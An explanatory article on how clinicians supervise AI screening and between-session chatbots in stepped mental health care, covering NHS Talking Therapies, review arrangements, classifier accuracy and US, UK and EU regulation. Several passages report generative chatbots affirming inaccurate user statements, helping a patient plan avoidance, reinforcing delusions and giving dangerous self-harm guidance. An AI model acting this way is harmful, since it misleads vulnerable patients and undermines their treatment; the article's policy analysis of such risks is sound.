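# Clinician oversight of AI in stepped mental health care and between-session support

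## Stepped care, automated tools and forms of supervision

Clinician oversight of AI in mental health care means that qualified staff supervise the software their service uses with patients. The software may screen people who ask for help, teach them about their condition, guide them through exercises or exchange messages with them between appointments. Staff decide beforehand what the software may do, read some or all of what it writes, respond to its alerts, and change treatments that are failing. Much of this happens in stepped care, where most patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help and move to a more intensive one if it does not.

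Software is attractive here mostly because patients spend so little time with a therapist. In *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026) point out that a patient in weekly therapy sees a therapist for one of roughly 112 waking hours a week. Patients usually also wait for therapy to begin, for three months in the paper's illustration of a typical year, and often get very little support after it ends.

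### Stepped care in England

NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression is a large and well-documented example from England. The national programme launched in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies. It treats adults with depression or an anxiety disorder; people whose main problem is psychosis, bipolar disorder or an eating disorder need a different service. In the year to March 2026, the programme received 1.81 million referrals and completed 674,683 courses of treatment, averaging 8.6 sessions each, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026).

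NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, last revised in March 2024) sets out the working rules. People can refer themselves, or a GP, hospital team or voluntary group can refer them. A clinician then assesses each person to decide whether the service is suitable, what the main problem is and which treatment to offer. The clinician also discusses risk and agrees a safety plan, however low the risk appears. The clinician records the main problem as a "problem descriptor", a diagnostic code that determines which treatments and questionnaires apply. Software may collect information before the assessment, through what the NHS calls a digital front door, but nobody should assign a descriptor until a clinician has completed the full assessment.

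Treatment in the programme starts at step 2, since step 1 is recognition and first advice, usually in a GP's surgery. Psychological wellbeing practitioners (PWPs) staff step 2. They train specifically in low-intensity treatment, which takes little clinician time per patient and includes guided self-help, teaching groups and online programmes with some human support. Treatment is usually six to eight 35-minute sessions, according to *CAT in NHS Talking Therapies Services*, a page from the Association for Cognitive Analytic Therapy. At step 3, high-intensity therapists give full courses of psychotherapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. National guidance suggests a workforce of about 35% PWPs and 65% high-intensity therapists.

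Some patients skip step 2. Anyone with post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety disorder should go straight to a high-intensity therapist, because the evidence for low-intensity treatment of those conditions is weak. The same generally holds for more severe depression.

The close supervision PWPs already receive is a useful yardstick for supervising software. Each PWP should have an hour a week alone with a supervisor to go through cases, plus at least an hour a fortnight of skills supervision in a group of no more than twelve. The case discussion opens with the patients' questionnaire scores and, over several weeks, should cover every open case, including those that seem to be going well. Supervisors should also observe some sessions, live or recorded. They therefore see every patient's scores but hear only some of what a PWP tells patients.

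### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

Those scores come mainly from two questionnaires that patients fill in at every session. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) has seven questions about anxiety, scored the same way, with a total from 0 to 21.

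NHS England counts a patient as a clinical case if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or 8 or more on the GAD-7. It also defines "reliable change", the smallest change in score that is unlikely to be measurement noise, as 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. A patient has recovered if they met at least one cut-off when treatment began and score below both at the end. For several anxiety disorders, a more specific questionnaire replaces the GAD-7 in this calculation.

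Questionnaire scores alone cannot confirm or rule out a diagnosis. People with social anxiety disorder often avoid the situations they fear, and a sizeable proportion score below the GAD-7 threshold even though the condition is disabling them. The ninth PHQ-9 question, about thoughts of death or self-harm, calls for particular care. NHS England describes standard risk questions as very poor predictors on their own and tells clinicians not to base decisions solely on them.

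### One patient's route through the steps

Leanne, an invented patient, is a 41-year-old school administrator who worries constantly and sleeps badly. Late one Sunday she opens her local service's website and a chatbot takes her referral. Many English services use a product called Limbic Access at this stage. According to NICE, which issues England's treatment guidelines, it collects contact details, eligibility, symptoms and questionnaire scores and turns them into a report for the clinician. Leanne scores 13 on the PHQ-9 and 15 on the GAD-7. A PWP reads the report, telephones her the following week to carry out the assessment, and agrees with her that the main problem is generalised anxiety disorder.

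She starts guided self-help at step 2. The PWP is now her treating clinician, responsible for her care. Between their sessions, an app can give her short lessons on how worry sustains itself (psychoeducation), lead her through an exercise in postponing worries to a fixed half-hour, and message her on Wednesday to ask how it went. She may also write to it when no one is on duty. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026), Ross Harper, the chief executive of Limbic, gives the example of a patient who cannot sleep at 3 a.m. and opens Limbic Care, the company's CBT chatbot, from the patient portal.

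After six sessions Leanne scores 12 and 14. Each score has dropped by one point, well short of reliable change, and both are still above the cut-offs. The PWP and supervisor discuss this in their weekly supervision hour and decide to offer her CBT at step 3. She may keep using the app there, with the high-intensity therapist reading a summary of her exercises before each appointment. By the end of therapy she scores 6 on both measures, which meets the programme's definition of recovery.

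Throughout this story, software affected what the clinicians knew, but it made no decisions about Leanne's treatment. If she had told the app on a Wednesday night that she could not go on, the outcome would have depended on whether and when anyone read the message.

### Scripted and generative tools

How hard that supervision is depends a good deal on how the software produces its words. A scripted tool uses fixed rules to choose among passages that people wrote in advance. NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026) gives the example of a referral tool that sends everyone with a PHQ-9 score above 15 to a specialist service. The rule does not distinguish a new crisis from a long-term condition that someone is already managing. But it applies the same way every time, and a clinician can read it, along with every sentence the tool will ever show, before the first patient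 uses the tool. Some tools use a statistical model to choose among fixed options, as Limbic Access does when it selects an anxiety questionnaire. Their choices are less predictable, but the list of possible outputs is still finite.

A generative tool composes each reply on the spot with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text. Nobody can check its replies in advance, and the same message may get a different answer tomorrow. Its mistakes are also harder to spot because they are fluent and usually kind in tone. Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, note that models make things up and tend to affirm what a user tells them even when it is inaccurate or unhelpful. Suppose Leanne writes that she would feel calmer if she stopped answering the phone at work. A scripted app will probably offer its next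 exercise, whether or not it is relevant. A generative one may warmly help her plan the avoidance that her treatment is meant to reduce, and a reviewer who skims the exchange will see an empathetic conversation.

Generative tools are also newer. *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Tools in Mental Health Service Delivery*, a 2026 scoping review, dates their rapid rise from 2024; before 2021, most AI in these services predicted outcomes or supported clinicians' decisions.

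This difference has led some researchers to treat the two kinds separately. Kabrel and colleagues accept that fixed-protocol products such as Rejoyn, an American prescription app for symptoms of depression, can run largely without clinical monitoring once a clinician has prescribed them. They argue that open-ended generative tools, for now, belong inside a care relationship that a clinician manages. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team tested the generative therapy chatbot Therabot in a trial with human monitoring, writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that no generative system is ready to treat diagnosed conditions on its own. In the same publication, the legal scholar Hank Greely agrees about the present but would drop the requirement for human oversight wherever developers can prove that care is at least as good without it. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron,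 also a contributor, would set the amount of oversight by the task, with little for booking appointments or standard advice on sleep and a great deal for diagnosis.

### What clinicians read, and when

"Human in the loop" is the usual term for clinician oversight of AI, but what the human does varies widely. Kabrel and colleagues use it to mean that a clinician or care coordinator stays responsible for the patient and that AI alone makes no clinically consequential decision. They say explicitly that it does not mean a therapist watches every exchange. For the messages themselves, a service can choose among three main arrangements.

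Review before sending requires a clinician to approve each AI message before the patient sees it. This is the only form of supervision that can stop a bad message from reaching the patient. However, it removes most of the benefit of a tool that can answer at 3 a.m., unless a clinician is available at that hour to approve the answer.

In review after sending, a clinician reads every message, but only after the patient has received it. Leanne gets her reply at once, and her PWP or a colleague reads it in the morning. The clinician can correct poor advice then, but a suicidal message that arrived at 3 a.m. will have waited hours for a clinician to read it.

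Under review by exception, clinicians read the conversations that software flags and a sample of the rest. The flags usually come from a safety classifier, a model that estimates whether messages show danger, such as suicidal thoughts. This arrangement appeals to large services because the workload does not grow with every message. However, a conversation the classifier misses will probably go unread unless it falls into the sample.

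Whichever arrangement a service picks, supervision involves two jobs. The first is supervising each patient's care, which means checking whether a patient such as Leanne is getting better and whether she needs something else. Her treating clinician does this and needs her scores and some account of what she has been doing in the app. The second is supervising the tool across all its users, which means checking whether it gives sound advice, whether it misses danger, and whether its behaviour changed after the last software update. A clinical reviewer, who checks conversations for quality or safety but treats none of the patients, can do much of this second job.

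Neither job can replace the other. A PWP with a few dozen patients will not notice a fault that appears in one conversation out of 500, and a reviewer who finds no faults in 500 conversations still does not know whether Leanne should move to step 3.

### Measuring a classifier

Three measures describe how well a classifier, or any screening test, separates danger from harmless talk. Take 2,000 conversations, of which 20 are truly dangerous. A classifier sorts them like this:

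| | Truly dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 1,881 of 1,980, or 95%. Although both figures are high, only 18 of the 117 flagged conversations that the clinician has to read are dangerous. This share, about 15%, is the positive predictive value.

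The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common dangerous conversations are. If 200 of the 2,000 conversations were dangerous, the same classifier would flag 180 of them along with 90 harmless ones, and two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A supplier that tests its product on a collection with many crisis messages can therefore report a higher value than any ordinary service would see. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would then miss more than two people.

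### How widely services use these tools

English services commonly use AI tools at referral, but use is much less consistent after that. NICE's assessment of referral chatbots reported that about 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services used Limbic Access. Harper told NPR in April 2026 that Limbic was deployed across 63% of the National Health Service and serving patients in 13 American states. The two percentages may have different denominators, and the second comes from the company itself, so they are poor evidence of how fast use has grown. For treatment, NHS England recorded 488,831 sessions of internet-enabled therapy in 2025-26, about 4% fewer than the year before, but that total does not separate AI tools from ordinary online courses.

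American figures mostly describe clinicians using AI for their own work. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 survey of 1,742 psychologists, 44% had never used AI tools at work, down from 71% a year earlier (Becker's Behavioral Health, *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI*). Only 5% reported patient-facing chatbots (Particle News, *psychologists ai use jumps even as safety concerns rise*). Psychiatrists show a similar pattern. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) found that most members did not use AI in practice and that note-taking was the most frequent use, at 26%. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told NPR that he was not seeing much clinical use, partly because the tools are poorly tested and expensive to run.

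One survey suggests that AI-written material also reaches patients unofficially, in services that have never bought an AI tool. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, found that 54.6% of 766 therapists in 30 countries had used generative AI in their practice, overwhelmingly ChatGPT. Of those users, 39.7% had made psychoeducation materials with it. Four in five respondents had received no professional training in AI. The survey used a convenience sample that was more than half German, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

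Patients also use AI tools of their own. NHS Providers cites a figure that 37% of adults have used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, two-thirds of whom used a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American psychologists said their patients were using AI, for purposes ranging from companionship to self-diagnosis.

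*Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, a Centre for Mental Health briefing of 25 November 2026, is the most recent British summary of the evidence. It warns against drifting into a system that is "digital by default" and calls for urgent research, regulation and public guidance on smartphone apps and general-purpose chatbots. It finds an established evidence base for tools that support human contact without replacing it and that respond to a need a clinician or support worker has already identified. Leanne's self-help app fits that description, but the chatbot that took her referral on a Sunday night, before any clinician had spoken to her, fits it less well. English services have adopted that kind of chatbot more widely than any other kind of tool.

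## Setting the tool's limits and naming who is responsible

Before Leanne's service gives its app to any patient, managers and clinicians have to decide what the app may do, who may use it, what patients agree to, who can switch it off and who is responsible for its mistakes. The law settles some of this. In Illinois, the app could not lawfully hold its conversations with her, even if her clinician read them closely.

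### Decisions before the first patient

A list of permitted tasks has to be specific enough for a reviewer to tell when the app has gone beyond it. A reviewer can check "explains how worry sustains itself, runs the worry-postponement exercise and asks on Wednesdays how it went", whereas "supports patients between sessions" would cover almost anything. The service should also list what the app must not do, such as diagnose, advise on medication or change the treatment plan. Generative tools can gradually cross these limits during a long conversation. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of a paper by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), notes that a chat can begin with general information and end in instructions. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change the fact that the tool has given an instruction.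 The service should therefore test whether the tool stays within its limits over whole conversations as well as when answering opening questions.

Exclusions keep the tool away from the patients whom a mistake would hurt most. Limbic's Unpacked, a supervised telephone therapy service in the United States, excludes people with suicidal ideation, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, as well as frail patients over 80, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). Someone has to keep checking eligibility, because a patient may become suicidal after enrolling. Long exclusion lists also limit what a service can learn from testing, since results from uncomplicated patients reveal little about how the tool would work for the people on its actual caseload.

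Patients need to know that they are writing to software, what it is for, who can see their messages and what to do in a crisis. Most importantly, they need to know when a human reads what they write. A patient who believes that her clinician sees every message may tell the app at night that she is suicidal and then wait for a reply from a person. A blunt statement such as "Nobody reads your messages between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m." prevents that misunderstanding. Patients should consent to using the tool separately from the general terms of use, and those who refuse or later withdraw should still get their treatment.

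But disclosure does little to make a tool safer. At an FDA advisory committee meeting on generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the cardiologist Thomas Maddox argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He said regulators may need to limit what such systems are allowed to do (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025).

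The treating clinician must be able to remove an individual patient from the tool the same day, and someone on duty must be able to stop it for everyone without waiting for the supplier. The service also has to decide what patients see when the app stops, because finding a blank screen at midnight could itself put a patient at risk.

### Who answers for errors

The committee did not agree on who should be responsible when a tool causes harm. One member, Dr Clarkson, asked whether responsibility would lie with developers, clinicians or patients, and called the matter poorly defined. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, said that developers should carry most of the responsibility when the tool directly causes harm, though misuse by others complicates the question. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that the organisation that deploys a tool now usually bears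 the liability, because technology companies have nothing like a malpractice system. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that companies would shield themselves behind an FDA authorisation.

A service cannot settle liability by drawing up a chart, because courts will apply their own rules. But it can decide who does each job, and after an accident that record will show who failed to do theirs. Leanne's service might fill it in like this:

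| Decision | Agreed rule | Who acts | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Lessons on worry, one exercise, a Wednesday check-in; no diagnosis, medication advice or treatment changes | Clinical lead approves; supplier builds the limits | Supplier if the app breaks the limits; service if it approved an unsafe task |
| Excluded patients | Under 18, suicidal plans, psychosis, mania, eating disorders | PWP checks at assessment and at each session | PWP for the check; service for the criteria |
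| Consent | Separate written form; patient can withdraw without losing treatment | PWP explains it and records the answer | Service for the wording; PWP for the explanation |
| Reading | PWP reads a summary before each session; clinical reviewer reads flagged conversations and a sample on weekdays | PWP and reviewer | Service if it gives them too little time; each of them for what they read |
| Software updates | 14 days' notice; reviewer repeats 200 test conversations before release | Supplier and reviewer | Supplier for an unannounced change; service for an untested one |
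| Stopping for one patient | Same day | PWP or duty clinician | Whoever received the concern |
| Stopping for everyone | Within an hour, with no need for the supplier's agreement | Clinical safety officer or on-call manager | Service |

Suppose the supplier replaces the underlying language model one Friday without notice, and over the weekend the app starts helping patients plan how to avoid what they fear. The supplier is responsible for the unannounced change. If the reviewer spots the problem on Monday and nobody stops the app until Thursday, the service is responsible for the three-day delay. The PWP is responsible if they read in a summary that Leanne has stopped answering the phone at work on the app's suggestion and do not raise it with her.

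The supplier's duties are binding only if they are in the contract. Hall Render advises organisations to check their rights to notice of updates, version control, audits and help after an incident. These rights matter particularly when the supplier builds on another company's model, since that company may change it without consulting the supplier or the organisation.

A named clinician needs enough time and knowledge to oversee the tool. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), the agency's briefing for the committee's meeting, warns that clinicians may not understand how to monitor such a tool, or may not be involved in the patient's use of it. Omer Liran, a committee member, asked how to stop companies from satisfying a "human in the loop" rule with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company employs counsellors to step in when its app detects risk, replied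 that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold the licence holders accountable. But if licence holders are accountable, a company could understaff its service and leave an overworked counsellor to take the blame, which is why the table assigns responsibility for reading time to the service.

### What the two APAs advise

The American Psychological Association says in its 2025 ethical guidance on AI for practising psychologists that AI should support professional judgement without replacing it, and that psychologists remain responsible for their final decisions. It also asks them to tell patients how they use AI, obtain informed consent, protect patients' data and check tools for bias and error.

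At the FDA meeting, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association called for stronger evidence before and after a product goes on sale, and for a public list of FDA-cleared mental health tools so that clinicians could tell them apart from wellness apps. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. She asked for human oversight and restricted access for high-risk uses, but said that without clear regulation, clinicians face liability, cost and extra work. When asked about alerts on a patient dashboard, she said that people often ignore frequent ones. Leaving final responsibility with the clinician is sensible for treatment decisions, which the clinician makes, but much less so for messages that software sends while the clinician is asleep and cannot review them.

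### The Illinois Act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, reminders and billing, and for "supplementary support", which covers keeping records and therapy notes, finding outside resources, and analysing anonymised data to track progress, subject to a professional's review. The professional remains fully responsible for everything the system produces.

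Section 20(b) lists what a licensed professional may not allow AI to do:

- decide on a client's therapy by itself
- "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication"
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- "detect emotions or mental states"

The Act allows AI to write a treatment plan if a clinician reviews it, but bans AI from therapeutic communication even with a clinician's review. It defines therapeutic communication to include any spoken, non-verbal or written interaction in a professional setting that is intended to treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. Its examples include guidance, therapeutic strategies, reassurance and empathy. A Wednesday message asking Leanne how her worry exercise went would almost certainly qualify. If she lived in Chicago, a licensed therapist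 could not legally give her the app, even if the therapist read every conversation the next morning.

It is less clear whether the Act allows AI to draft messages that a clinician then approves and sends. The AI arguably does not "directly interact" with the client, but the Act limits permitted uses to tasks that do not involve therapeutic communication, and drafting a therapeutic message probably does. A cautious service would get legal advice before relying on the word "directly".

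Because of the last item on the list, the ban may cover safety classifiers as well as chatbots. A classifier that flags suicidal thoughts is, on any ordinary reading, detecting a mental state, and the Act makes no exception for safety.

A scripted app that follows fixed rules may fall outside the Act, which borrows its definition of AI from the Illinois Human Rights Act and so covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Public self-help materials are exempt if they do not purport to offer therapy. Physicians, including psychiatrists, are outside the definition of a licensed professional, so the list of forbidden uses does not apply to them directly. But this does not clearly permit them to use AI in those ways, because section 20(a) requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public.

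The consent rule is narrower than the ban. It applies when a professional uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. The professional must tell the patient in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and must obtain written consent that the patient can revoke. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. After a hearing, the state can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation.

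### Nevada, Utah and the laws of 2026

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Nevada's 2025 law bars suppliers from offering AI programmed to provide services that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided them. The law also largely limits clinicians to administrative uses of AI. Clinician supervision therefore does not make a therapy chatbot legal in Nevada.

Utah allows mental health chatbots, but suppliers must disclose that the user is talking to AI, and the law restricts what they can do with users' data. The state's Office of AI Policy also offers therapists a 54-page letter on best practice, according to a paper from the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. A supervised service can therefore operate in Utah with official guidance.

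Five more states passed restrictions in 2026. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. "Ban" covers quite different laws here:

- Colorado's law took effect on 12 August. It prohibits AI therapy chatbots and restricts how psychologists, counsellors, social workers and other therapists use AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).
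- Maine's law forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional delivers it, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman.
- Tennessee's law, in force since 1 July, targets AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health* reports a $5,000 civil penalty for each violation and a right for individuals to sue.

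On that description, an app that is openly presented as software and supervised by a therapist might be lawful in Tennessee but unlawful in Illinois. Abir Aldhalimi of Yale, who compared the laws of Illinois, Utah, New York and Nevada, calls them fragmented. A service that treats people across state lines would need to know where each patient is and switch the chatbot off in some states.

California nearly joined the stricter group. Its Senate Bill 903 would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. The bill's sponsors included the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed the bill.

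### Arguments for and against strict bans

Supporters of bans say patients mistake chatbots for therapy. Gretchen Rydin, a Colorado state representative, gave that reason for her state's law in a statement that DHInsights published. She added that clinicians could still use AI for administrative work. Two researchers, Dr Agnew and Dr Ong, told the FDA committee that general-purpose language models can reinforce delusions and had given dangerous guidance on self-harm. A ban is also simple to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot talks to patients about their problems much more easily than whether clinicians read enough of what it writes. A law that required only "supervision" would encourage the thin staffing that Liran worried about.

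The main counterargument is the shortage of therapists. *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* (Pluribus News) reports that advocates say chatbot therapy can fill gaps in care. For someone on a waiting list, the alternative to an app is often no help, or a general chatbot that no clinician monitors. According to *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025), Liran accepted that something is better than nothing, "but only if the benefits outweigh the risks". Jacobson told the committee that regulation should consider how widely people already use unregulated models. He asked the FDA to support purpose-built systems with expert-reviewed data, crisis pathways and human oversight.

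Bans fit the dangers of unsupervised products better than those of supervised ones. The Illinois Act treats an app whose conversations a clinician reads every morning the same as one with no clinician review, so a therapist gains no legal advantage by supervising more. Patients in Illinois can still use a general chatbot, but their therapists cannot offer them a monitored one instead. This flaw is serious, and it would be reason enough to reject the ban if supervised tools had already proved safe and effective. Until they have, a state could reasonably keep its ban but exempt trials and closely monitored services, which would also produce the missing evidence.

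### The FDA's committee and discussion paper

At the federal level, the FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. It asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who had refused therapy.

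FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members saw possible benefits, chiefly earlier and wider access to care, and discussed conditions for prescribing the tool. A clinician should first evaluate the patient fully, including for substance use or metabolic conditions that could cause the symptoms, and the clinician and patient should have a plan in case those symptoms worsen. The prescriber should receive information about the patient's use. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the committee, said he would feel the same obligation as with a drug because "I'm the one who wrote the prescription." Several members wanted clinicians to review conversations, at least at first. They were far more worried about an over-the-counter version, especially one that diagnosed depression by itself, and about any version for children.

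The agency developed some of these ideas in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. It rates the risk of a function on two scales. One is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The other is how independently the software acts, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, gives its four levels:

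1. offering information without directing anyone
2. directing someone's action
3. taking action under a health professional's supervision
4. acting fully autonomously

Advice can be high-risk even when the software takes no action itself. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA's paper ranks suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low-risk and telling someone whether chest pain needs an emergency department as high-risk. By the same logic, a general lesson on sleep would rank low, and advice on whether a suicidal patient should seek help tonight would rank very high.

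A service controls the two scales in different ways. Supervision changes how independently the tool acts, but it does not make a missed suicidal message less serious. Excluding high-risk patients limits that harm more directly. A service that relaxes its exclusions because it has hired more reviewers is therefore replacing one kind of protection with another.

The paper also discusses letting a device onto the market with less certainty about its benefits and risks in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating the original tests, checking for declining performance and having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. One question in the paper, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is how manufacturers, clinicians and institutions should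 divide this work. Other software might do some of the monitoring, but Hall Render notes that this software would also need evaluation.

Abrams had argued before the committee that manufacturers must deal with changes in a model's behaviour before authorisation, and that the FDA too often approves first and evaluates problems later. Lenz also doubts the exchange, because in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such trades even where its guidance allows them. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. The paper is not even draft guidance, so placing a tool at the supervised level currently gives a service no legal permission.

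### The TEMPO pilot

TEMPO, by contrast, already lets some unauthorised devices into supervised care. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that the agency may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while a manufacturer collects data on real patients. The device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not pose a potential serious risk to health. Eligible conditions include depression and anxiety. The FDA expects to select up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

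The permission applies only to care under ACCESS, a Medicare payment programme. The pilot does not protect a clinic that gives the same unauthorised device to its other patients. Applicants may need to supply safety data, a plan to reduce risks and a schedule for reporting adverse events, for example every six months. The FDA expects them to seek ordinary authorisation eventually.

The requirements that the FDA may waive include its rules on informed consent and on institutional review boards, the committees that check the ethics of research. A service taking part in the pilot should still tell patients that the FDA has not authorised the device and that the manufacturer is collecting data on how it performs. The pilot does not suspend state law, so a company with the FDA's agreement to offer a therapy chatbot under TEMPO could still break the Illinois Act by offering it in Chicago.

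### Device and clinical safety rules in the UK

Britain has no equivalent to the Illinois Act. An English service may let a chatbot talk to patients between sessions if the service and the chatbot's supplier meet the rules on medical devices and clinical safety.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) generally regulates software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating depression. The manufacturer then has to show that the software meets the safety and performance requirements for its risk class. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have also had to plan how they will monitor a device in use, investigate and report serious problems, correct faults and tell customers about them. A supplier that describes its chatbot as a wellbeing product may avoid these duties, so a service should compare that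 description with what the chatbot will do for its patients.

Two NHS standards in England deal with clinical risk from health software, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained to manage this kind of risk. The officer oversees a hazard log and a safety case. The hazard log records what could go wrong and how the organisation will prevent it. The safety case gives the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

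In Leanne's service, one entry in the log might be "patient discloses suicidal intent overnight and nobody reads it until morning". The controls might be an on-screen crisis message, an automatic alert to the local crisis team and excluding patients with current suicidal plans. The supplier's safety officer cannot complete that entry, because the supplier does not know who is on duty on a Sunday night. The service's officer should review the log whenever the software or the staffing changes. The PWP, not the officer, remains responsible for each patient's treatment.

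Regulators are still working out how to judge generative tools under these rules. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE launched a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and developers work through difficult cases together. According to MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), the sandbox will examine the evidence and safeguards these technologies need, and clinicians and people with experience of mental health problems will take part. It has only just opened for applications, so services buying a chatbot now have to write their hazard logs without its findings.

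### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. An organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty does not require a clinician to approve every message.

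Under the EU AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is generally high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. That will probably include many therapy chatbots. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately.

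## Supervising automated screening and referral

At referral, the patient has no treating clinician yet. When Leanne typed her answers into the chatbot, the only safeguard against a mistake in its report was a PWP who would read it and then talk to her.

### From first answers to a treatment step

A service has eight jobs between a patient's first message and the choice of a treatment. Software can do the first two alone and help with the next two.

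| Job | Who does it | May the tool do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect contact details, symptoms and questionnaire scores | Tool | Yes, if patients can also refer themselves by phone or other means |
| Check age and GP location | Tool | Yes, if it directs people it turns away to another service |
| Flag risk | Tool | It may raise a flag but may not declare anyone safe |
| Summarise the answers | Tool | It may draft; the clinician also needs the original answers |
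| Read the report | Clinician | No |
| Contact anyone who may be at risk | Clinician | No, though the tool can show crisis numbers meanwhile |
| Assess the patient and record the main problem | Clinician | No |
| Allocate a treatment step | Clinician | No |

The eligibility check is safe to automate because the criteria are simple. Software can tell someone who lives outside the area to go elsewhere, as a receptionist would. Automatically turning people away because of their symptoms is harder to justify. Clinical experts told NICE that excluding anyone without a clinical assessment goes against the national manual, and the companies replied that their tools do not exclude users automatically. NICE also found little evidence about what happens to people whom a service refers elsewhere, so a careful service would count them and telephone a sample.

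Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, a rival to Limbic Access, flags people as at risk if they meet criteria that the service has chosen. It offers them mindfulness exercises during the referral, and a professional reviews their answers. A clinician should see flagged people sooner, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that someone is safe, partly because patients can skip questions. Limbic Access lets patients submit a referral with minimal details, then asks whether they will also answer clinical questions. About 3% decline. In a service with 10,000 such referrals a year, that is 300 people, and clinicians know little more than their name, age and address. A service that sorts its list by severity should put these people near the top.

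Summaries can leave out important information without the clinician noticing. Experts advising NICE worried that the algorithms might present information selectively and so lead clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis. For example, a patient might score zero on the PHQ-9 question about self-harm but write in a free-text box that she cannot see the point any more. A summary that reads "moderate depression, no risk indicated" would match her score on that question but omit this possible sign of risk. The clinician should therefore see her own words beside the summary, and should ask about risk regardless of the summary.

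Limbic Access can also suggest a problem descriptor. NICE left this function out of its assessment because the manual reserves the choice of descriptor for a clinician, but a service that buys the tool can still use it. It would be sensible to hide the suggestion until the clinician has recorded an opinion, which would also let the service see how often the two agree.
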